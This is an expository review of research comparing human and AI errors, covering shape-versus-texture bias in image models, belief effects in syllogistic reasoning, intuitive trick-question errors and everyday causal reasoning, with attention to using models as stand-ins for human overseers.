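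Learning from captions does not reliably lead a model to make humanlike mistakes. Three other encoders of similar size that had learned from captions scored 0.365, 0.302 and 0.216. The lowest score came from a version of EVA02. Another version, which had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, scored 0.368, so within that pair the model that learned from captions made mistakes less like people's. DINOv2-B, which had learned from pictures without any text, scored 0.441, nearly as high as CLIP. Athreya and Malladi conclude that the training objective matters more than the type of model, which fits their data, although no single objective did well every time.

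A model's resemblance to people on one task was also a poor guide to its resemblance on others. Two of the other tests showed three coloured marks or three objects and asked which was the odd one out. The only right answer is the one people choose, so these tests measure shared judgement rather than shared mistakes. A model that always picked the same position would have agreed with people on 35% of the colour questions and 39% of the object questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most human-like of the open vision-language models on silhouettes, agreed with people on 35% and 32%. GPT-5-Nano, whose mistakes on silhouettes were the least human-like of all the closed models, agreed with people on 71% and 55%, more than any of the fifteen encoders. Choosing between these two small models by their silhouette results would have meant picking the one that agreed less with people on both odd-one-out tests.

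## Shape or texture: whether sharing a human preference means sharing human errors

Cue-conflict images show the shape of one object covered in the texture of another. People nearly always name the object that matches the shape, while standard image networks mostly name the one that matches the texture. Many researchers have tried to give networks the human preference for shape, and their results help show whether a model that shares a human bias also fails on the same items as people.

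### Making the pictures and computing the score

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They used style transfer, which adjusts a picture until a neural network's internal activity matches the photograph in layout and the texture picture in surface statistics. The resulting image might show a cat with elephant skin.

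They made five pictures for each pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of them, shape and texture came from the same category, so there was no conflict and the team left them out of the score. On the other 1,200, the score is:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

An answer that matches neither cue doesn't count. In the example below, the model is invented, but the person's figures are close to the experiment's averages.

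| | Named the shape | Named the texture | Named something else | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 930 | 40 | 230 | 930 / 970 = 96% |
| Model | 300 | 600 | 300 | 300 / 900 = 33% |

### The original experiment and its critics

Ten people judged the pictures. They were told to click on the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16, all trained on ImageNet photographs. Much deeper networks, wider ones and more compact ones also relied mostly on texture.

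The team suspected that the texture bias came from the training pictures, because a patch of fur or feathers is often enough to label an ImageNet photograph. They repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly kept the shapes but made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but it labelled only 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76% for one trained on the originals.

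Critics object that the pictures are artificial in ways that push networks towards texture and people towards shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, and that participants answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes. The background does seem to matter, because in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), ordinary networks scored much higher on shape bias when the background texture was removed and the shapes were left unchanged. This raised their scores as much as training on stylised pictures did. Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in a 2018 control experiment, where they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still went by shape,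 but the networks' texture bias was weaker.

It is also unclear how well people can recognise the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for groups of raters, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In a second control from 2018, ten other people were told to click on the texture but still chose the shape most of the time. The original team concluded that people find it extremely hard to ignore shape, but given the low agreement on textures, some participants may not have known what the texture was.

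In one respect, the forced choice understates the contrast, contrary to the objection that it exaggerates it. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet networks free to use any of their 1,000 categories named the shape on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21%. When the researchers allowed only the benchmark's own categories, the networks named the shape on 20% and the texture on 30%, so the restriction made them look less biased towards texture.

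A stronger form of the objection is that a choice between two cues can't show how much an observer depends on either. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much of their accuracy people and networks kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when the researchers smoothed the photographs to reduce fine texture. When they cut the photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Shuffling leaves the texture almost unchanged, so a network that needed only texture should have kept most of its accuracy. The smoothing result is weaker evidence because, by the paper's measurements, about half of the texture remained.

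The contrast between 96% and 22% therefore probably overstates how differently people and ResNet-50 recognise ordinary objects. The two still differed clearly on the shuffled pictures, where participants chose from written category names, so the icons could not have affected their answers.

### Size against training

Shape bias has not reliably increased with model size. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 23% for ResNet-50 and 29% for ResNet-152, which is three times deeper. Among models that learn to match pictures with captions, one with 5 billion parameters scored 62%, while a related, more accurate model with 8 billion scored 57%. ViT-22B reached 87%, but its very large training set may have contributed as much as its size.

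Researchers have obtained much larger differences by keeping the network the same and changing what it learns from:

| Network | Training | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs repainted as paintings | 81% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs from ecoset, another large collection | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | The same ecoset photographs, degraded at first and gradually made clearer | 90% |
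| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 60% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions, then ImageNet photographs | 32% |

In the last pair, further training on ImageNet removed nearly half of a model's shape bias, which fits the original suspicion about ImageNet. The role of captions is less clear, and they may increase shape bias only in some designs. A ResNet-50 trained with captions had a shape bias of 21%, about the same as one trained on ImageNet labels, but *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language guidance shifted image models markedly towards shape.

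Shape bias also changes during a single training run. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested saved versions of one CLIP model from before training to the 65th pass through its data. Its texture bias was strongest early on and then declined, although the model's size never changed. They tested only whether the correct shape label or the correct texture label fitted each picture better. Even a model that recognised nothing would get a score this way, so their figures aren't comparable with those above.

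The 90% in the table comes from Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They compiled decades of measurements of how visual sharpness and sensitivity to contrast and colour develop from birth to age 25. They then degraded the training pictures to match, so that a network learned first from blurred pictures with little contrast or colour and then from increasingly clear ones. In the main version, each pass through the data represented two months of life. All the tests used clear pictures.

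The ResNet-50 scored 90%, which is within the human range. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 92% to 99% for individual adults, and *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) reports 88% for children aged four to six. The ResNet-50 also scored slightly higher than ViT-22B, which has nearly a thousand times as many parameters.

The strongest shape bias came with some loss of accuracy. A milder version of the diet reached 70% shape bias and was about two percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, while an intermediate version reached 83% and was about four points less accurate than ordinary training. Lu and colleagues also tested parts of the diet separately. On a smaller set of pictures, the intermediate version reached 85%, while gradually improving contrast sensitivity alone gave 73% and gradually reducing the blur alone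 gave only 41%. Showing the same range of degraded pictures in random order produced a weaker shape bias than showing them in order of age. The diet increased shape bias in all eight other network designs they tried.

Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a model shares this human preference. The result also lets experimenters make a small model more human in one respect without enlarging it, provided they know what experience gave people the preference. But nobody has a comparable record of how people develop the biases that affect how they judge an AI's arguments, so experimenters have no similar experience to copy.

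### Changing the preference with a prompt

Vision-language models, which combine an image model with a language model, fall between standard networks and people in shape bias. When Gavrikov and colleagues asked them to choose the best description from a list, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. The size of the language model made little difference. With the same image model, LLaVA-NeXT scored 59% with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 57% with 13 billion and 56% with 34 billion.

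In another test, the models wrote short captions. When the researchers excluded captions that named none of the 16 objects, the three versions had shape biases of 67%, 65% and 74%, with the largest version now the highest. The apparent effect of size can therefore depend on which answers the researchers count.

The image model passes on information about both shape and texture, and the language model usually picks one with near certainty, which suggests that wording could influence the choice. Gavrikov and colleagues used another language model to search for effective prompts, and these moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little change in accuracy. A version with a larger language model was no easier to steer. People can be steered to a similar extent. In the 2018 control, those told to ignore shape still had a shape bias of about 70%, down from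 96%.

A model's shape bias also depends on how the examples are presented. Psychologists usually measure shape bias in children by teaching them a made-up name for an object and asking which other object has the same name (*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, 2022). Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three commercial models similar tasks in which shape competed with colour (*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, 2025). The models generally favoured shape, and in the naming tasks they favoured it more when they saw pictures than when they read descriptions. They also gave more weight to whichever feature a description mentioned first. A model can therefore share people's bias in one version of a task but not in another, even if only the word order differs.

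### Whether the mistakes follow

Shape bias doesn't measure how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of one model that names the shape on 8% of pictures and the texture on 2%, and another that does so on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%. Wolff and colleagues note that a model could get a high score by naming the shape on a few easy pictures and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest.

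The problem also affects comparisons between real models. Of the vision-language models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested with lists of options, InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B had the highest shape bias, at 74%, followed by InternVL-Chat 1.1 at 68%. But their overall accuracies imply that InternVL-Chat named the shape on 61% of the pictures and InstructBLIP on only 53%. InstructBLIP named both the shape and the texture less often than InternVL-Chat and gave more answers that matched neither. Its shape bias was higher because the gap between the two models was proportionally larger for texture.

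Shape bias is also limited as a way to compare mistakes, because it ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. Error consistency counts only the shape as correct, so by that measure the person in the first table made 270 errors. Shape bias ignores 230 of them, or about 85%.

Researchers have nevertheless found some connection between the two measures. In a supplement to their 2020 paper on error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with networks that had learned from varying amounts of stylised pictures:

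| Shape bias | κ with people on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% (standard ResNet-50) | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

The most shape-biased network closed about 80% of the gap to people in shape bias, but only about half of the gap in κ, which was 0.331 between two people. Some of the rise in κ may also come from the scoring, because a network that names the shape more often is closer to people in accuracy and so can reach a higher κ. If the most shape-biased network named the shape on half of the pictures, its κ could have reached about 0.45, against about 0.12 for the standard ResNet-50. Only four networks were tested, all on the pictures that define shape bias, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects a closer match in individual mistakes.

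Vision-language models fit the same pattern. Gavrikov and colleagues found that these models were more shape-biased than ImageNet-trained networks and made errors more like people's on cue-conflict images. The scoring was the same, so the same doubt applies.

Shape bias and κ with people are less closely related on the full model-vs-human benchmark, where most of the pictures contain no conflict between cues. ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87% and the smaller OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 had one of 60%, yet their κ with people was practically equal. OpenCLIP with blurred pictures had a shape bias of 96%, and its κ was higher than that of the image generator Imagen, whose shape bias was 99%.

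A network with a high shape bias isn't necessarily good at recognising shapes. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a larger shape, as clouds can form a face. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 9% of the pictures. Networks trained on stylised pictures have some of the highest shape biases, but a ResNet-50 trained this way named the shape in only 14%. The network with the strongest developmental diet named it in 36%.

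A model can become more like people in preferring shape over texture while becoming less like them in other ways. As the CLIP model studied by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues lost its texture bias during training, its responses to distorted pictures matched people's ratings of image quality less and less closely.

Wolff and colleagues' blurring experiment separates the two measures most directly. As blur increased, shape bias kept rising after κ had peaked and begun to fall. Strong blur removes texture, so a model that still recognises one of the two cues will nearly always name the shape. But it also makes the model fail on many pictures that people, who saw them unblurred, recognised easily.

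## Reasoning errors: syllogisms, believable conclusions and everyday problems

People who oversee an AI often have to judge whether an argument holds up. Psychologists have studied how people go wrong at this since the early twentieth century, often with syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of an invalid one:

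- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which establish only that flowers and roses both need water. The flaw is obvious in another argument of the same form: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. Someone who accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about mice is judging whether each conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises.

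Psychologists call this a content effect. A human overseer with this bias may approve an AI's faulty reasoning because the conclusion sounds right. Like shape bias, it is measured as an average, so two observers can share it and still misjudge different arguments.

### Believable conclusions in people and models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested only language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They later gave the same problems to nearly 1,000 people in the UK and published the comparison as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Each person answered one question from each of three tasks.

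The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", where the logical ending is false in the real world. People and all five models were nearly always right, and the content made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

The syllogisms came in 12 sets of four. Each set used the same three terms to make valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People and all the models did better when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. For three of the models, the study's regressions imply these accuracies:

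| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

Flan-PaLM 2 is a version of the larger PaLM 2-L that Google trained further to follow instructions. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their content effects were not necessarily weaker. Gemma 7B, a small open model, performed poorly overall but still showed a strong content effect on syllogisms, so a model doesn't have to be large to share this human tendency.

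The human bias is also asymmetric. In a 1983 experiment that Lampinen and colleagues took as their model, people accepted about 90% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Lampinen and colleagues' own participants showed a similar asymmetry, as did PaLM 2-L, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M did not, and mostly accepted arguments with believable conclusions and rejected those with unbelievable ones.

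The researchers compared people's and models' accuracy on each syllogism, after allowing for its validity and believability, to see whether both found the same arguments hard. When people were 10 percentage points more accurate on one syllogism than on another, the models were about 5 points more accurate on average. This is evidence of some overlap beyond the shared bias. The true overlap may be larger, because only about 13 people judged each syllogism, and imprecise estimates of human accuracy tend to make this kind of relation look weaker. Each person judged only one syllogism, so it is impossible to calculate how often two people misjudge the same ones and use that as a ceiling for the models' results.

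The third task was the Wason selection task, a puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule. The correct answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as "anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21."

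In this version, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. People who answered within 80 seconds got roughly 8% right with arbitrary rules and 12% with realistic ones. Slower participants got roughly 16% and 38%. The models were generally more accurate than people and gained more from realistic rules. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also beat a human control group on a similar task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

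On the Wason task, people and models showed the same average effect but made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models did this less often and more often chose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the F card. The researchers found no significant relation between the rules people got wrong and those the models got wrong, but people did so badly that a relation would have been hard to detect.

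The models' mistakes also depended on how the researchers determined each model's answer. In the main analysis, they used the answer whose probability rose most when the model was given the question. When they instead used the answer with the highest probability, some models' mistakes were more like people's, and PaLM 2-L got more than 75% right in every condition. ResNet-50's results on silhouettes also depended on how its answer was determined.

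### The same bias, different mistakes

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured content effects in ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their score averages two gaps in accuracy:

content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

Each term is the model's accuracy on that kind of argument, and "plausible" means that the conclusion is true. A score of 0 means that plausibility made no difference on average, and a score of 1 means that the model judged only plausibility. The researchers asked for an answer either at once or after step-by-step reasoning. They report these results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

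| | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Valid, implausible | 61% | 93% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible | 68% | 87% | 91% | 99% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Content effect | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

The smaller model had the weaker bias, probably because it is newer and its developers trained it to write long chains of reasoning. Letting either model reason before answering removed most of the bias. An experimenter who wants a stand-in that shows the same bias as people would therefore have to ask the model for quick answers, even though the people being replaced may have plenty of time to think.

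When Qwen3-14B answered at once, it showed a clear content effect but seldom made the typical human mistake of accepting invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. It accepted only 9% of these, but rejected 39% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions. As an overseer, it would reject sound arguments for surprising conclusions, whereas the people in the 1983 experiment were more likely to accept bad arguments for things they already believed. An oversight technique that protects against one of these mistakes might not protect against the other.

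Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They took a model's average internal activity when it labelled arguments valid and subtracted the average when it labelled them invalid, which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They did the same for statements the model labelled true and false. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two unrelated judgements, one of which was whether a request was harmful. Adding the "true" direction to a model's activity could make it label an invalid argument valid, and models in which the validity and truth directions were more alike had larger content effects. This is good evidence that the models partly fail to separate validity from truth. It is not known whether people make the same mistake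 for a similar reason.

Poddar and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They asked 14 models, ranging from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, whether the conclusions of 160 syllogisms followed from the premises. They scored each answer against the argument's validity and, separately, against the believability of its conclusion. The answers matched validity much better than believability, which the researchers describe as the opposite of how people reason.

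A capable model would almost inevitably get this result because of how the answers were scored. The researchers asked only about validity, which agreed with believability for 82 of the 160 syllogisms. A model that judged validity perfectly would therefore score 100% on validity and 51% on believability, even if it knew exactly which conclusions were believable. The gap between the two scores mainly shows that the models followed the instruction to judge validity.

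In a more direct test from the same data, the models showed the same bias as people. Twelve of the 14 were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The difference was below 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 points among the weakest. Half of the syllogisms used made-up words, which the researchers counted as unbelievable, so the bias on meaningful arguments may be stronger. Poddar and colleagues found that reasoning ability depended more on a model's design than on its parameter count, and that models that reasoned better were less biased.

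### Four sizes of one model

The studies so far mostly compare models that differ in many ways besides size. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compares the four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XXS, XS, S and L). It uses the versions trained only to predict text, without further training on human preferences.

They also removed believability by using syllogisms about groups such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, where no conclusion is more believable than another. In each premise, all, some or none of one group belong to another, or some do not. Combining these premise types with the possible orders of the terms gives 64 forms. In 27 of them, a conclusion follows about the two groups that no premise directly connects, and in the other 37 the right answer is "nothing follows".

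The human answers came from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people judged all 64 forms, choosing one of eight conclusions or "nothing follows". The models chose from the same options after reasoning step by step. Eisape and colleagues gave each model 30 versions of every form, with different occupations, and sampled 30 responses to each version. They took the most frequent conclusion as the model's answer.

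On the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. The two larger models did better than people, but the largest was slightly less accurate than the second largest. The forms that the models did badly on were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several forms that people usually got wrong. A large PaLM 2 model used in place of people would therefore not make some of the mistakes that people make, and would add few of its own, at least on these 27 forms.

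To compare wrong answers as well as right ones, the researchers calculated how often people and each model chose each of the eight conclusions for each form, then correlated each model's 216 probabilities with people's. The second-largest model was closest to people according to the results section, but the largest was closest according to the discussion. Either way, the model whose answers were most like people's was one of the two that were more accurate than people. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the similarity, because a hypothetical reasoner that always picked a valid conclusion correlated less well with people.

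Some of the similarity came from a shared bias related to the order of terms. When premises go from artists to bakers and then from bakers to chemists, people prefer conclusions that start with artists. When the order is reversed, they prefer conclusions that start with chemists, although the order makes no logical difference. All four models showed the same bias, somewhat more strongly than people, and it did not clearly grow or shrink with model size.

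The other similarity is in specific mistakes. When a syllogism is hard, people usually give many different wrong answers, but on a few forms nearly everyone gives the same one. From "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", people overwhelmingly conclude that no artists are chemists. This doesn't follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The right answer, which people gave only 3% of the time, is that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists and none of them are artists. PaLM 2 also did very badly on this form at every size, and its accuracy fell as the models grew.

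Eisape and colleagues looked for such fallacies by measuring how far the answers to each form departed from the usual relation between accuracy and variety. The three strongest human fallacies also stood out in the models' answers. Across all 27 forms, larger models' departures matched people's more closely, even though these models were also more logical.

The comparison leaves out the 37 forms, more than half of the total, in which no conclusion follows. The models almost never answered "nothing follows" on these forms, so their accuracy was close to 0%. People also tend to avoid that answer, but much less. The models' results were partly due to the method. When the researchers asked PaLM 2 to judge each conclusion separately as valid or invalid, "nothing follows" became a much more common answer. This method was less accurate on the 27 forms with a valid conclusion, but its answers correlated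 better with people's than those of any other method tried. The most accurate prompt may therefore not be the best one for using a model as a stand-in for people.

Eisape and colleagues got different results when they repeated the study with three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, though they had less chance to adjust the method. Llama 2 was about as accurate as people on average, but it failed on some forms that people find easy and solved some that people find hard. Its answers correlated with people's much less than PaLM 2's did. An experimenter who chose the model family closest to people in accuracy would have picked Llama 2, even though its mistakes were less like people's.

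The study also examined how the PaLM 2 models' errors changed with model size. A psychological theory holds that people judge a syllogism by imagining a few individuals who fit the premises, and sometimes then search for a counterexample. Using a program based on this theory, Eisape and colleagues simulated 923 reasoners that differed in habits such as how often they searched for counterexamples. The larger PaLM 2 models behaved more like the simulated reasoners that searched often, even when the comparison covered only wrong answers. Llama 2's wrong answers showed no such trend, so larger models do not always make errors that resemble those of more careful reasoners.

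### Intuitive errors that appeared with size and then disappeared

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 150 problems with a tempting wrong answer and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. When was the cave half full? Many people answer 30 days, but the answer is 59, because the colony doubled on the last day.

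| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | under 5% | over 80% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The models are listed from weakest to strongest. Those up to GPT-3-curie mostly gave wrong answers that few people would give, and their right answers were largely accidental. The larger GPT-3-davinci models understood the questions well enough to give the tempting wrong answers, and did so more often than people. These errors suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

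No model in the table resembled people in both the number and the kind of its mistakes. About 89% of people's wrong answers were the tempting ones, compared with 84% for GPT-3-davinci-003, but that model was hardly ever right. ChatGPT-3.5 was closer to people in accuracy, but only 37% of its wrong answers were the tempting ones. These figures are averages over all the problems, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-3-davinci-003 avoided the tempting answer on the same problems as people.

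Tempting errors became more common as models grew, but size may not explain the later drop. ChatGPT was trained differently from the earlier models, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the causes. ChatGPT also usually wrote out its reasoning, so Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether this explained the drop by asking for the shortest possible answer. ChatGPT-3.5 stayed about as accurate, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, so written reasoning was not the main explanation.

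The same model's mistakes also varied widely with the prompt. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting errors from 80% to 29%. Its right answers rose from 5% to 28%, but its other errors also rose, from 15% to 43%. Solved examples helped more. On one type of problem, two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%.

The pattern also appeared outside mathematics. The researchers asked 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 answered 72% of them as if the assumption were true, while ChatGPT-3.5 identified the false assumption in 74% and ChatGPT-4 in 88%.

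*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) used a different set of tasks and found less human-like errors. Most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones that human biases lead to. GPT-3.5 gave answers with a human bias most often, at 21.7%. If correct and logical answers also count as human-like, GPT-4 is the most human-like model, at 73.3%, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters is the least, at 8.3%. Whether the stronger or the weaker GPT model resembles people more therefore depends on the definition of "human-like".

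### Everyday problems

Syllogisms and trick questions are unusual tasks, and newer models may have seen many of them in training. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) instead tested simple reasoning about everyday events. In one problem, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove. In some versions, the reader has to work out the cause instead of the outcome.

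The 142 participants got 71% of the problems right, when guessing would give 50%. Details that should make no difference had large effects. In a follow-up, 79% of people saw that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% saw this for stew.

These errors tended to recur, so they were not just lapses of attention. A second group of 70 people were later shown the problems they had got wrong again, and the odds of a wrong answer were 3.8 times as high for those who had failed the first time. A model can match human errors only if they are stable in this way, and the moderate correlation of 0.60 between the two rounds suggests that even people only partly match their own earlier answers.

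Of the 46 models tested, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters fitted the human answers best. It got 61% right, a lower score than people's. The 31-billion-parameter version was about as accurate as people but fitted their answers less well. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right, and their answers were also less like people's because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

The problems fell into 11 categories, each with two framings. Across these 22 groups, Studdiford and Lupyan found a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and how strongly the 12-billion-parameter model preferred the right answer to the wrong one. This very high correlation means that the model and people found roughly the same categories hard, not that they performed equally well. On problems about directions from nearby objects, for example, people were right 58% of the time, while the model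 on average clearly preferred the wrong answer. As a stand-in overseer, the model would misjudge many cases that most people get right.

The model also agreed with people on individual problems, though less strongly. Within 15 of the 22 categories, it matched individual participants about as well as participants matched each other. On problems that differed only in details, such as whether they mentioned coffee or stew, its correlation with people was 0.40. Simple measures of how common the wording was did not explain the agreement.

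Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the models' human-like answers in their attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to relevant structure, such as whether a painting was north or south of someone, while others responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain. Switching off the content heads reduced the models' resemblance to people more than switching off the structure heads or random ones. It also reduced accuracy, so general damage may explain some of the effect. Still, much of a model's resemblance to people seems to come from the same sensitivity to content that makes it unreliable, so training that removes the unreliability could make the model a worse stand-in.

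### Whether a middle size is closest to people

Several of these results suggest that models become more human-like as they grow, then less so. GPT-3-davinci made more of the tempting human mistakes than weaker and stronger models did, and a medium-sized Gemma 4 fitted everyday reasoning best. Such a peak can appear even if no model reasons like a person, because very weak models often fail by misunderstanding the question and very strong models rarely fail. Only models in between can make many human-like mistakes.

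If that is the reason, the model size at which the peak occurs depends on how hard the task is. On the bat problem and similar problems, the peak fell among the largest models of their generation. On everyday problems, a 12-billion-parameter model did best, and much larger models were already past the human range. A harder test would probably shift the peak towards stronger models.

Evidence within single model families that resemblance to people peaks and then declines is weaker. The second-largest PaLM 2 model may have been the closest to people overall, but the match with human fallacies improved with size. In Llama 2, that match got slightly worse with size. Gemma 4 is consistent with a peak, but the frontier models that resembled people less come from other developers. The peak in OpenAI's models coincides with a change in training.

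Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested a wider range of sizes, using 54 open models from 23 families with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. They gave the models written versions of 13 psychological tests and compared each result with published human data. Models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others, and this shared component of the scores was closely tied to model size. But larger models' results were not consistently closer to people's, so parameter count predicts how well a model will do on such tests much better than it predicts how closely the model will resemble people.

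### Shared effects that hide different errors

*CogBattery*, which tests more than reasoning, shows how a model can reproduce a well-known human effect for different reasons than people do. In one test, the model reads a series of letters and reports whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a different distance. Both people and models mistakenly report a match more often for lures than for ordinary letters that match nothing nearby. But models also report a match for 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, even though models can see the earlier letters and people have to remember them. This excess remained in models with 27 billion parameters or more.

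The Stroop test, in which one has to name a colour and ignore a conflicting colour word, gave a similar result. The conflict lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. Because accuracy fell in both groups, a study that reported only the direction of the effect would have counted the models as human-like. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models were given written colour labels instead of coloured ink, which may explain some of the difference between them and people.

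Hou and colleagues also compared how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence does not help separate the answers, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57 on general-knowledge questions. In a separate task where the models could make a low or a high bet on each answer, 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. The models' weaker separation could distort an oversight experiment in which the supervisor passes on only the labels it is sure of, because a small model would filter out fewer of its mistakes than a person would, even if both started with the same ones. An experimenter could instead use the probabilities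 that models assign to their answers, which separate right from wrong about as well as people's confidence does.

Wrong answers are more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their data included 6,261 different wrong grids from people and 4,166 from reasoning models.

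The researchers looked for the mistaken rule behind each wrong grid by starting with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed small edits that might produce the wrong grid, and the researchers ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced exactly that grid. This method found an explanation for about half of the wrong answers from both people and machines. The other half may reflect quite different mistakes.

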